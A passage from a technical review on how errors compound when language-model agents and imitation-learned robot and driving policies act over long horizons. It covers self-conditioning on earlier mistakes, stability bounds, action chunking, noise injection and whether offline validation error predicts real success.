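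Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Length alone would lower accuracy equally for every history. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further as their share rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

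Asking models to reason step by step before answering did not remove the effect. However, Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, and this task doesn't require them because the context still lists all the words. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped the other models, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older turns.

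Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures of web, household and general-assistant agents. They judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are subjective, and an agent that repeats a bad search may have failed for another reason.

### Results on newer models

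In other tasks, reasoning has protected models less well from earlier mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check those solutions first. Qwen3-32B, from the same family that was stable in the running-total task, fell from 65% to 41% on a set of competition problems when the prompt included one incorrect solution. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore performance on most tasks. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new answers were also closer in structure to the incorrect solution than answers written without it.

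Stronger models lost less accuracy. After reading one incorrect solution, GPT-5's accuracy on four competition sets changed by between +1 and −6 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by between 0 and −4. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so changes this small are uncertain. Most of the incorrect solutions came from models other than the one being tested. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its own answers.

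Effects in ordinary conversations vary more. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports an average gain of only 0.027 from replacing a model's own earlier turns with short neutral text, across 2,973 pairs of runs, and finds that the effect depends on which turn is replaced. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in context. The correct replies brought no significant average gain in ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text. Under one overly detailed prompt, though, replies drifted away from the reference within ten turns and never recovered.

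Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found that accuracy fell more in older, smaller models when their own replies stayed in the context. On 48 mathematics problems revealed a piece at a time, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own replies. Including the replies also makes the context longer, so errors in them may not explain the whole difference.

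Past errors can even accompany better performance if the agent corrected them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines agents that had recovered from one error and later made another. They recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type as the first and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This difference may be partly because some types of error are easier to correct than others.

### Inserting errors to test an agent

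Sinha and colleagues' experiment can serve as a diagnostic for any agent whose single steps a developer can grade.

1. The developer runs the agent and collects mistakes that it actually makes.
2. For a fixed task and step, the developer prepares one history without mistakes and others that contain some of them, all of similar length and format.
3. The agent takes the next step from each history, many times.
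4. The developer grades each step by whether it is right in the situation the agent now faces, and compares the error rates.

A simple model shows why the comparison matters. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was correct, and let a be the chance after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong one. As the run gets longer, the share of wrong steps approaches a/(a + 1 − b). The table gives the average number of wrong steps in a 100-step run when a = 0.5%.

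| Error rate after a wrong step (b) | Wrong steps in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 4.4 |
| 99% | 16.3 |
| 100% | 21.5 |

If the expert makes no mistakes, the held-out error is 0.5% in every row, because the agent never sees a wrong previous step in a step-scored test. The diagnostic estimates b. In practice, the whole history can matter, as it did in the running-total task, so the developer should also vary the number of errors in that history.

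When an agent changes files or databases, any cleaned-up version of its history needs to match the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved 319 situations in which an agent had stored a wrong value while filling in a plan, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from them. With the unedited history, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. This fell to 44% when the researchers edited the history to show that the agent had stored the correct value but left the wrong value in the environment. With a truthful note about the mistake, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% with a note that had no useful content.

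If a developer removes an error from the history but leaves its effects in the environment, the "clean" condition may be harder than the one with the error. Restoring the environment too solves this, but the comparison then includes any extra difficulty caused by the damage. To isolate the effect of reading about the error, the developer has to keep the environment fixed and change only the record of what happened, while keeping that record accurate.

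*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, largely because its wording is still in the context. Deleting the failed call removes that wording, but if nothing else has changed, it also returns a deterministic agent to the context that produced the call, so the agent makes the same call again.

Accuracy on clean histories is a poor substitute for the diagnostic. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved individual spatial-reasoning problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the context. The rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 figure is too low to distinguish from zero, so how often it solved a problem from a clean start did not reliably predict how often it solved that problem after errors.

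## Continuous actions and unstable systems

Robots and vehicles usually act by choosing real numbers, such as a steering angle or the force at a joint. If the expert steers 3.00 degrees to the left and the agent steers 3.01, the difference is harmless, but an exact comparison counts it as an error. More data doesn't solve this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that sees n exact examples of a gently varying curve. The learner can predict new points to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its predictions are never exactly right.

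The held-out error ε is then 100%, and the limit T²ε becomes T², although no run can lose more than T. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for the log loss also fails, because two deterministic policies whose actions always differ slightly never produce the same run. Developers therefore measure the distance between the agent's action and the expert's, usually as a mean squared error. The harm from a given distance depends on the system the agent controls.

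### Deviations that shrink or grow

Suppose a vehicle starts exactly on the expert's path and the agent adds the same small error e at every step. The simplest model of what follows is

next deviation = a × current deviation + e

where a describes how the vehicle, under the agent's control, responds to being off the path. The table shows the deviation for e = 1 mm.

| Multiplier a | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
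|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 1.2 m | 138 m |

With a multiplier of 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10 mm no matter how long the run is. With a multiplier of 1.1, the agent would need an error below a thousandth of a millimetre to stay within 10 cm of the path for 100 steps. Making the agent ten times as accurate keeps it within that distance for only about 24 more steps.

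A system is *exponentially stable* if the effect of any disturbance fades by at least a fixed factor per step. In Simchowitz and colleagues' definition, two runs that start in different states and receive different actions satisfy

distance after t steps ≤ Cρᵗ × starting distance + sum over steps k of Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ × difference in actions at step k

where ρ is below 1 and C allows for some growth at the start. (This C is not the coverage ratio.) Control engineers call a system open-loop stable if this holds when the actions follow a fixed list, and closed-loop stable if it holds while a policy reacts to the state. A hanging pendulum with friction is open-loop stable. A broom balanced on a hand is stable only in closed loop.

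If the system is exponentially stable under the *agent's* control, the action error limits the extra cost. For costs that change by at most one unit per unit of change in state or action, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the average action error, summed over the run, where L is the most that the agent's action can change per unit of change in the state. With C = 1 and L = 1, this factor is 30 for ρ = 0.9 and 300 for ρ = 0.99. But recordings show at most that the system is stable under the *expert's* control.

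### Two systems that produce the same recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this difference can be disastrous even when the task is otherwise favourable. In their problems, the expert is deterministic, and its policy and the system's dynamics are smooth. The system is exponentially stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The learner receives n recorded runs but doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise.

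The result concerns "simple" policies, which have no memory and whose average action varies smoothly with the state. Policies that also add random noise, with the same distribution in every state, are called "simply stochastic" and are included. For any training method that produces such policies, there is a system in the family on which the loss is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the action error achievable on recorded states, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The loss stops growing at a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The result covers both behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged rewards.

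The proof uses two systems that the recordings can't tell apart. Two of the state's coordinates, x and y, matter here. In the recordings, x is zero from the second step on, so they show how the expert responds to y but not how it responds to x. An agent that copies the response to y still has to choose a response to x. If it pushes x by a times its current value, then for one choice of the constants each step multiplies x by

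1.25 + a in one system, and −0.94 + a in the other

These multipliers are always about 2.19 apart, so at least one of them has an absolute value of 1.09 or more. The best compromise, a = −0.16, makes x grow by about 9% per step in both systems, so after 100 steps x is nearly 8,000 times as large.

Only a tiny initial deviation in x is needed. Half of the runs start in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve and brings x to exactly zero in one step. The agent has learned the curve only approximately, so its action leaves x slightly away from zero.

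Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In the one with the multiplier 1.25, x would grow by itself, but it also changes y, and y pushes x back. The expert's response to y cancels this push, so the expert also responds to x directly. An agent that copies only what the recordings show cancels the push without responding to x, so x can grow. It could avoid this by responding to y differently from the expert, but more recordings wouldn't reduce the resulting error. A developer who knew the dynamics could consider only policies that keep the system stable.

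The result is worse without open-loop stability. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that are stable only under the expert's control. In a run of T steps on these systems, the loss is at least a constant times 2ᵀ times the achievable action error, up to a fixed cap. This holds for any training method and any policy it produces, including policies that have memory, make random choices or react abruptly. The factor 2ᵀ passes a million after 20 steps. For a run of 100 steps, the proof requires a state with at least about 43 dimensions.

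Both worst-case results show that no training method is safe on every system of these kinds, but they don't show how often real robots resemble the hard systems. They are also consistent with the recovery limit uTε_own, since the expert, unlike the agent, could bring the system back at any time.

### A validation loss that falls while the agent gets worse

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a slightly milder version of the 1.25 system, with a four-dimensional state. They trained a cloned policy with squared error on 8,192 recorded runs and let it act for up to 32 steps. They measured failure by the largest deviation in x, which the expert keeps at zero.

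As training went on, the error on held-out recordings fell, but the agent deviated more in its own runs. A developer who chose the version with the lowest held-out error would have chosen one of the worst. This result is stronger than the earlier finding on Walker2d, where versions with nearly the same squared error earned different rewards.

The experiment compared the cloned policy with two controls that had learned nothing. One always applied zero input, and the other applied random noise. Both had larger deviations at first, but the system's own stability kept these from building up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. The zero policy would do badly on a step-scored test, because the expert responds to y. The comparison somewhat favors the zero policy because the measure ignores y, and the system was designed to be difficult.

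### Wider recordings and less simple policies

In the hard example, the recorded states lie on a line. Recordings that also included states with small positive and negative values of x would show how the expert responds to them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning works if the recorded states at each step after the first are *well-spread*, meaning that their density varies smoothly over a region and few of them are near its edge. The policies must also be smooth, and the system must be stable under the expert's control, though not necessarily on its own. The upper bound on the loss then grows in proportion to T, because a smooth agent with a small average error over a spread-out region can't be far wrong anywhere near the expert's path. Recording more runs doesn't provide this spread if the runs are all alike, as the human laps in the kart game were.

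Policies that change over time, use memory or act at random can also help. For example, a single coordinate might be multiplied at every step by the same factor, either +1.1 or −1.1, without the agent knowing which. Any smooth policy that depends only on the current state responds to small deviations in a nearly fixed proportion, so the deviation grows for at least one of the signs. An agent that assumes a plus on odd steps and a minus on even steps cancels the deviation exactly within two steps. An agent with memory can work out the sign from the effect of its last action. An agent that guesses the sign at random has a 50% chance of cancelling the deviation at each step, so after ten steps a deviation remains in only about one run in 1,000, but in that run it is very large.

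Random guessing works here because the size of the random push depends on the state. A *diffusion policy*, which refines random noise into an action over several stages, can have this kind of randomness. It may produce either of two very different actions in one state and nearly the same action every time in another. Developers usually adopt diffusion policies to imitate experts who have several ways of doing a task, but in the simulation a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning even though the expert had only one way.

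Rounding actions to a finite set would make exact agreement possible again. Robot models that generate actions as tokens do this, often by dividing each coordinate into equal bins. More recordings don't remove the rounding error, which can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the loss grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable under the expert's control and the rounded policy meets a strict smoothness condition. The condition requires similar states to lead to nearly the same action with high probability. A deterministic policy's errors can still grow exponentially even if its action changes gradually with the state. Cao and Xie also show that a learned rounding scheme can have a small error on the expert's actions and still cause a large loss, and that equal bins are less prone to this.

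### Executing several actions without looking

In *action chunking*, the agent observes the state once, predicts several actions and executes them before observing again. Reacting less often helps if the agent's reactions destabilize an otherwise stable system, although control engineers are usually wary of acting without feedback.

In an invented example, a deviation shrinks by 10% per step if left alone. The agent reacts by pushing in the wrong direction by a fifth of the deviation, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1. The agent wrongly models this reaction as halving the deviation at every step, so it plans a chunk with pushes of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, times the deviation it saw at the start.

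| Actions per chunk | Deviation after one chunk, starting from 1 | Deviation after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 9,400 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 63 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.005 |

The planned pushes die out because the agent expects to succeed, which gives the system's own stability time to reduce the deviation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the real system is open-loop stable and the policy keeps some simulated system stable, a long enough chunk limits the total squared deviation to a constant times the squared action error on recorded states, regardless of the horizon. The simulated system doesn't have to be accurate, and the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants.

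The agent has to execute the chunk, because predicting eight actions and using only the first does not reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated robot-arm task, with 100 recorded runs from a deterministic expert that saw the full state. Agents that executed slightly longer chunks succeeded far more often, while the number of actions they predicted mattered less. Success fell again for very long chunks. A fast low-level controller tracked the target positions sent to the arm, which made the system open-loop stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had no such controller, and chunking severely reduced its performance.

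Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue instead that chunking helps mainly by making up for a policy's limited memory. Human experts rely on memory, but most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. A policy that copies an expert's long pause may wait forever, because two frames don't show how long it has already waited. If it commits to a chunk of actions, it gets past the pause.

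To test this, Zeng and colleagues varied the expert. When policies learned from human demonstrations in four simulated tasks, chunks of medium length worked best. When they learned from experts who used only information that the policy could also see, executing one action at a time worked best. In a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and hidden counts to such an expert made medium chunks best again. Giving the policy 16 to 20 frames of human data reduced the best chunk length to one or two actions. Three rounds of expert corrections, a variant of DAgger, hardly changed the best length.

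The disagreement may come mostly from the amount of data. With only 100 recorded runs, Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks of four worked best for an expert without memory, which they attribute to compounding error. The effect largely disappeared at 200 runs or more, and Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 or 100. Zhang and colleagues' expert also succeeded in only about 70% of its attempts, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that keeping only the successful runs could have made it seem to have memory. They compared the two explanations directly on only one task, so stability may matter more on others.

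Longer histories also risk the copycat problem, but more data helped here too. With 200 scripted recordings, policies with long histories still did poorly when they executed fewer than four actions at a time. With 1,000 recordings, the best long-history policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best policy given two frames.

### Adding noise to the expert's actions

Chunking doesn't help if the system is unstable on its own, so Zhang and colleagues change the recordings for that case. They let the expert act normally in half of the runs, and in the rest they add a small random push to each of the expert's actions but record the action the expert intended. The agent therefore sees how the expert responds to being slightly off course. Pomerleau's shifted camera images had the same purpose, but he had to calculate the right response himself.

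The noise doesn't need to cover every direction. The agent's mistakes reach the system through its actions, and so does the noise. The directions in which small mistakes grow fastest are also those in which the noise spreads the recorded states most. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the system is stable under the expert's control, then

total squared deviation ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × squared action error on the mixed recordings

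where σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise gives a lower limit, up to a maximum that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are.

The recordings need to include clean runs because noisy ones can miss the expert's normal path. In a system with many action coordinates, random pushes nearly always have about the same total size, so the recorded states form a shell around the path and hardly ever lie on it. An agent could match the expert in all of these states and still be wrong on the path itself.

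Zhang and colleagues tested adding noise to actions on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, in runs of 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, cloning with enough noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which adjusts the noise to the agent's errors over several rounds. On Humanoid, simple noise gave reliable gains, while the multi-round methods sometimes did worse. Storing the noisy action instead of the intended one ruined the agent's performance when the noise was large.

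From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated, adaptive queries to an expert. The theorem supports this for smooth systems, and the experiments support it for two simulated robots with computer-generated experts. It is less clear whether the conclusion holds for systems with abrupt contacts, which aren't smooth, or for delicate work in which random pushes could damage something. They leave open how much repeated queries would add. The expert still has to perform new runs, so an existing archive of clean demonstrations isn't enough.

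Noisy recordings are useful for testing as well as training. In the two-system example, noise would move x away from zero, so an agent that responds wrongly to x would have a visible error on held-out noisy runs, even if its error on clean runs were close to zero.

### What an action error is worth

Mean squared action error has no fixed relationship to success. Suppose agent A adds an error of 1 mm at each step and its existing deviation from the path is multiplied by 1.1, while agent B adds 10 mm and its deviation is multiplied by 0.9. B's mean squared error is 100 times A's, so a test that scores each step separately ranks A far ahead. A stays closer to the path for the first 24 steps, but after 100 steps it is 138 m away, while B is 10 cm away.

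Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in trained agents on a synthetic system much like the one in the earlier simulation. They cloned an expert with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions, and every agent reached a training error of at most one in a million. The deviations still grew exponentially for the agents with the shortest chunks, which observed the state most often, and longer chunks reduced this growth.

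A developer therefore has to check stability under the agent's control separately. In a simulator, the developer can apply the definition directly by running the agent twice from nearly the same state, with the same random numbers, and recording the distance between the two runs at every step. If the runs start 1 mm apart, then after 20 steps they are 0.12 mm apart with a per-step multiplier of 0.9, and 6.7 mm apart with a multiplier of 1.1.

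The check has to cover many starting states and directions. In the two-system example, a small push along y fades, so only a push along x reveals the problem. The check also has to last about as long as the task, since a deviation multiplied by 1.01 at each step grows by only 22% in 20 steps but becomes nearly 145 times as large in 500. On a real robot, the developer can apply small pushes instead, although sensor noise may hide slow growth.

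## Held-out error and real performance in robots and vehicles

Researchers can check whether held-out error predicts performance by measuring both on the same set of policies. They usually report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the results fit a straight line. Spearman's ρ is the rank correlation, which would ideally be −1 because lower error should go with more success. Some also report the *regret*, which is the success rate of the best policy minus that of the policy a developer would choose by lowest held-out error alone.

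These measures concern ranking and reveal little about the level of performance.

### Driving tests beside the expert's path

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours of driving). They tested each network at several points in its training. The full-run test was 25 trips through a town and weather that were not in the training data, and the step-scored test measured the squared steering error on recordings. The correlations below exclude the half of the models with the highest held-out error.

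| Held-out recordings | Correlation with success (absolute value of r) |
|---|---|
| Forward camera, expert driving normally | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, noise added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |

Like the noise, a camera turned 30 degrees to the side adds views that the expert's normal driving lacks, roughly like those from a car that had veered off course.

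Changing the error measure also strengthened the correlation, even with normal driving and a single camera. It rose from 0.39 to 0.61 when Codevilla and colleagues used absolute instead of squared error, and to 0.65 when they only checked whether the network steered left, right or straight on. Another measure counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the expert's steering angle by more than a set fraction of that angle. In 12 comparisons in which only one design choice varied, the best driver scored best on this measure 10 times and on squared error 6 times, while guessing would have identified it four or five times.

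Two of their models had similar held-out errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first had made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

Later work found the same gap in nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dauner and colleagues showed in 2023 that a plan's distance from the human driver's path had no meaningful correlation with performance in full runs. The method that ranked first in nuPlan's step-scored test that year did poorly when it had to drive. On another benchmark, a small network matched the best step-scored results using only the car's own speed and acceleration, much like the agents that copy their past actions.

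Newer tests score a plan by its simulated results instead of by how closely it matches what the human driver did. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the policy sees a recorded scene once and plans a few seconds of driving. A simulation carries out the plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded routes, and the score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. The NAVSIM score correlated better with scores from full runs in nuPlan than nuPlan's own step-scored measure did. The correlation rose further when the full runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, closer to the length of the plan. The policy never has to react to the results of its plan, so the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the test as open-loop.

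Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add states beside the expert's path. Their test, NAVSIM v2, has four steps.

1. The policy plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene, and a simulation carries out the plan and scores it.
2. The researchers have already prepared more scenes around the place the human driver had reached after those four seconds. These start up to 2 metres to either side and at 5-metre intervals along the road, and software generates the camera images.
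3. The policy plans again from each of these scenes, and the simulation scores every plan.
4. The test averages the new scores, giving more weight to scenes that start near the end of the first plan. It then multiplies this average by the first score.

The weight is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the end of the first plan and the start of the new scene. With the default σ² of 0.1 and distances in metres, a scene half a metre away counts 29% as much as one that starts exactly where the plan ended, and a scene a metre away counts less than 1% as much. This resembles the reweighting of recorded states, except that the weights depend on where one short plan ends, so the developer doesn't have to run the agent through a whole drive.

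Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners' scores on the test with their scores on full 8-second runs in the nuPlan simulator. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 when the test used only its first stage. The plan's distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with scores on the full runs. Most of the improvement over this older measure therefore came from scoring the plan's outcome, and a smaller part came from adding states beside the path.

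The planners in this comparison received exact positions and maps, so the result doesn't show whether the generated images are realistic enough for a policy that drives by camera. The researchers also removed starting points where the car would already have hit something or left the road, so the test covers recovery from small departures but not serious ones.

### Rankings across current driving benchmarks

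Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight driving methods tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a full-run test on 220 short routes in CARLA, where other vehicles react to the car. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, and NAVSIM ranked 25 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order as Bench2Drive.

With only eight methods, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Most of the Bench2Drive scores also come from a single evaluation each, and repeating an evaluation with a different random seed can change the score by about 5 points.

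Two of the three misordered pairs involve SafeDrive, a cautious method that ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but Bench2Drive penalizes cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small delay can grow during a full run. A car that is slightly slow loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

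This could explain why NAVSIM's progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the full-run score, compared with 0.45 for its collision score. The collision scores also varied less, with all eight methods scoring between 97.8 and 99.5.

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human's path and full-run score, across the seven methods with a published distance. The values they print give about −0.14 instead. With so few methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so their conclusion doesn't change.

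*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that few earlier researchers had studied these links outside simple settings. It also warns that offline metrics based on estimated collisions have problems similar to those of plain prediction error.

### Scoring the moments that decide success

Averaging error over all steps gives a harmless error the same weight as one that can make the task fail. When a robot moves a bottle, the gripper has to line up precisely with the bottle, but once it has grasped the bottle, it can take many routes to the target. The demonstrations contain more steps of carrying the bottle than of grasping it, so differences in the route can make up most of the average error.

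*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy only on the short intervals where accuracy matters most. An AI model marks the parts of each held-out demonstration where the robot makes contact, positions something precisely or handles something it could easily drop. The method then processes the policy's predictions as the robot's software would, for example by averaging overlapping action chunks. It compares them with the expert's actions, allowing for small differences in timing, and takes the median squared error inside the marked intervals.

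Huang and colleagues tested 27 policies in a robot simulator, with 20 runs on each of 12 tasks. Critical-interval error had a Pearson correlation of −0.74 with success and a rank correlation of −0.87. For ordinary squared error, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.61. The policy with the lowest ordinary squared error succeeded in 10.8% of its runs, while the one with the lowest critical-interval error had the highest success rate, 53.3%. The next table shows the rank correlations for each group of policies.

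| What varied | Policies | ρ, ordinary error | ρ, critical-interval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Amount of data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Ordinary error ranked versions from a single training run perfectly but almost reversed the order when the amount of data varied. This reversal depends mainly on the policy trained on 20% of the data, which clearly did worst, succeeding in 10.8% of its runs. It had the lowest ordinary error of the five policies but the highest critical-interval error. The other four, trained on 40% or more of the data, succeeded in 17.5% to 20% of their runs, and these rates are too close to rank with 240 runs each.

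Most of the improvement comes from the choice of intervals. Measuring ordinary error only on those intervals, with no other change, moved the rank correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. The correlation stayed about the same until the researchers shifted the intervals by more than 40% of their length, so the AI model doesn't have to mark them exactly.

On a real robot arm, Huang and colleagues compared four policies per task, each trained on a different number of object-environment combinations. For two tasks, the held-out demonstrations came from the same data set as the training data. The new error ranked the four policies correctly in three of four comparisons, and ordinary error did so in one. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24. For the other two tasks, different people recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, and the new error's rank correlations ranged from −1.00 to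 +0.40. A policy can have a high error simply because it moves in the style of its own demonstrators.

### A robot that never starts

A policy can score perfectly at the decisive moments of a task and still fail because the robot never reaches them. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports this in many runs on a low-cost robot arm, which had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The paper compares four types of policy, each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly, and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into actions. SmolVLA and π0.5 start from pretrained vision-language models.

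Cowling scored 82 saved versions of these policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 runs on the real arm, mostly ten per version. The held-out error here is the average distance between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. Some of the Diffusion Policy versions were trained on "trimmed" demonstrations, from which he had cut the idle time before the demonstrator first moved.

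| Policy type | Versions | ρ with success | ρ expected from the amount of data alone | ρ among versions with equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

More demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two would correlate even if the error contained no other information. This could explain the correlations in the third column, which look encouraging, at least for ACT. To estimate the effect, Cowling simulated results in which a version's chance of success depended only on its type and number of demonstrations. The simulated correlations, in the fourth column, are about as strong as the real ones. A developer could have ranked the versions of each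 type as well by counting their demonstrations as by measuring their error.

Across policy types, higher held-out error tended to go with higher success. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success over the table's five rows was +0.90. Five rows in random order would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The policy types also execute different numbers of actions before taking a new observation, and errors grow for actions further in the future, which raises ACT's average. A clearer result is that untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error of all but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

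In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. The same happened in 47% of SmolVLA's runs and in none of ACT's or π0.5's. Testing on held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Staying still can even improve the held-out score, since it is the correct action during the idle time at the start. Cowling compares this to the inertia problem in driving.

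Trimming the demonstrations raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. Its held-out error got slightly worse, although the trimmed and untrimmed tests contain different steps and aren't strictly comparable. External shift also contributed to the failure to start, because the room was darker during the tests than during the recordings. The untrimmed policy started in 16 of 50 runs under brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 before.

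When the arm did start, the held-out error predicted success much better. SmolVLA and π0.5 execute equally long chunks, so their errors are comparable. With 200 demonstrations, the errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5. SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the runs in which it started, and π0.5 in 73%. But SmolVLA started in only 21 of 40 runs, so its overall success rate was 38%, compared with 73% for π0.5. Among all SmolVLA versions, the error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success in the runs in which the arm started.

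Cowling suggests checking for this failure offline by showing the policy the first frames of each held-out demonstration, when the arm is still at rest, and seeing whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared the results of this check with how often real arms start moving.

Which error is measured also matters. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise added to actions, and their training loss measures how well they do this. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose to between two and five times its initial value during training, while the error of the actions they finally produced stayed level or fell. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its planned training.

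### Why comparisons across types fail

Held-out error can rank policies correctly within each type and still give the wrong order overall, as in this invented example.

| Policy | Held-out error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Type X, long training | 4 | 30% |
| Type X, medium training | 5 | 20% |
| Type X, short training | 6 | 10% |
| Type Y, long training | 7 | 90% |
| Type Y, medium training | 8 | 80% |
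| Type Y, short training | 9 | 70% |

The rank correlation between held-out error and real performance is −1 within each type but +0.54 across all six policies. Type X might have a weakness that the recordings don't show, such as failing to start. Longer training improves both types, but held-out error can't measure the difference between them.

Real policies show a similar contrast. According to Wang and colleagues, a Waymo team found that the step-scored loss and the full-run failure rate of its driving models followed a regular curve within one family of architectures, but not across families. An older robot study, *Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023), compared four versions of a policy from a single training run. The robot earned more reward as the held-out error fell, and a version trained for too long had higher error and lower reward. This fits the perfect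 ranking by training steps in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation showed that comparing versions from one run isn't always reliable either. Cowling also cites a 2021 study in which the version with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best one.

In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest search for a better offline measure. They trained 281 policies to make a five-fingered robot hand grasp a network cable's connector and plug it into a socket, and ran about 1,700 trials. They calculated 67 offline measures, including held-out loss, distance from the expert's actions and the smoothness of the predicted movement.

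With 67 measures, about three would pass an ordinary 5% significance test even if none were related to success. Abbas and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests. They also required at least ten policies per comparison and a correlation that kept its sign when they left out any single policy.

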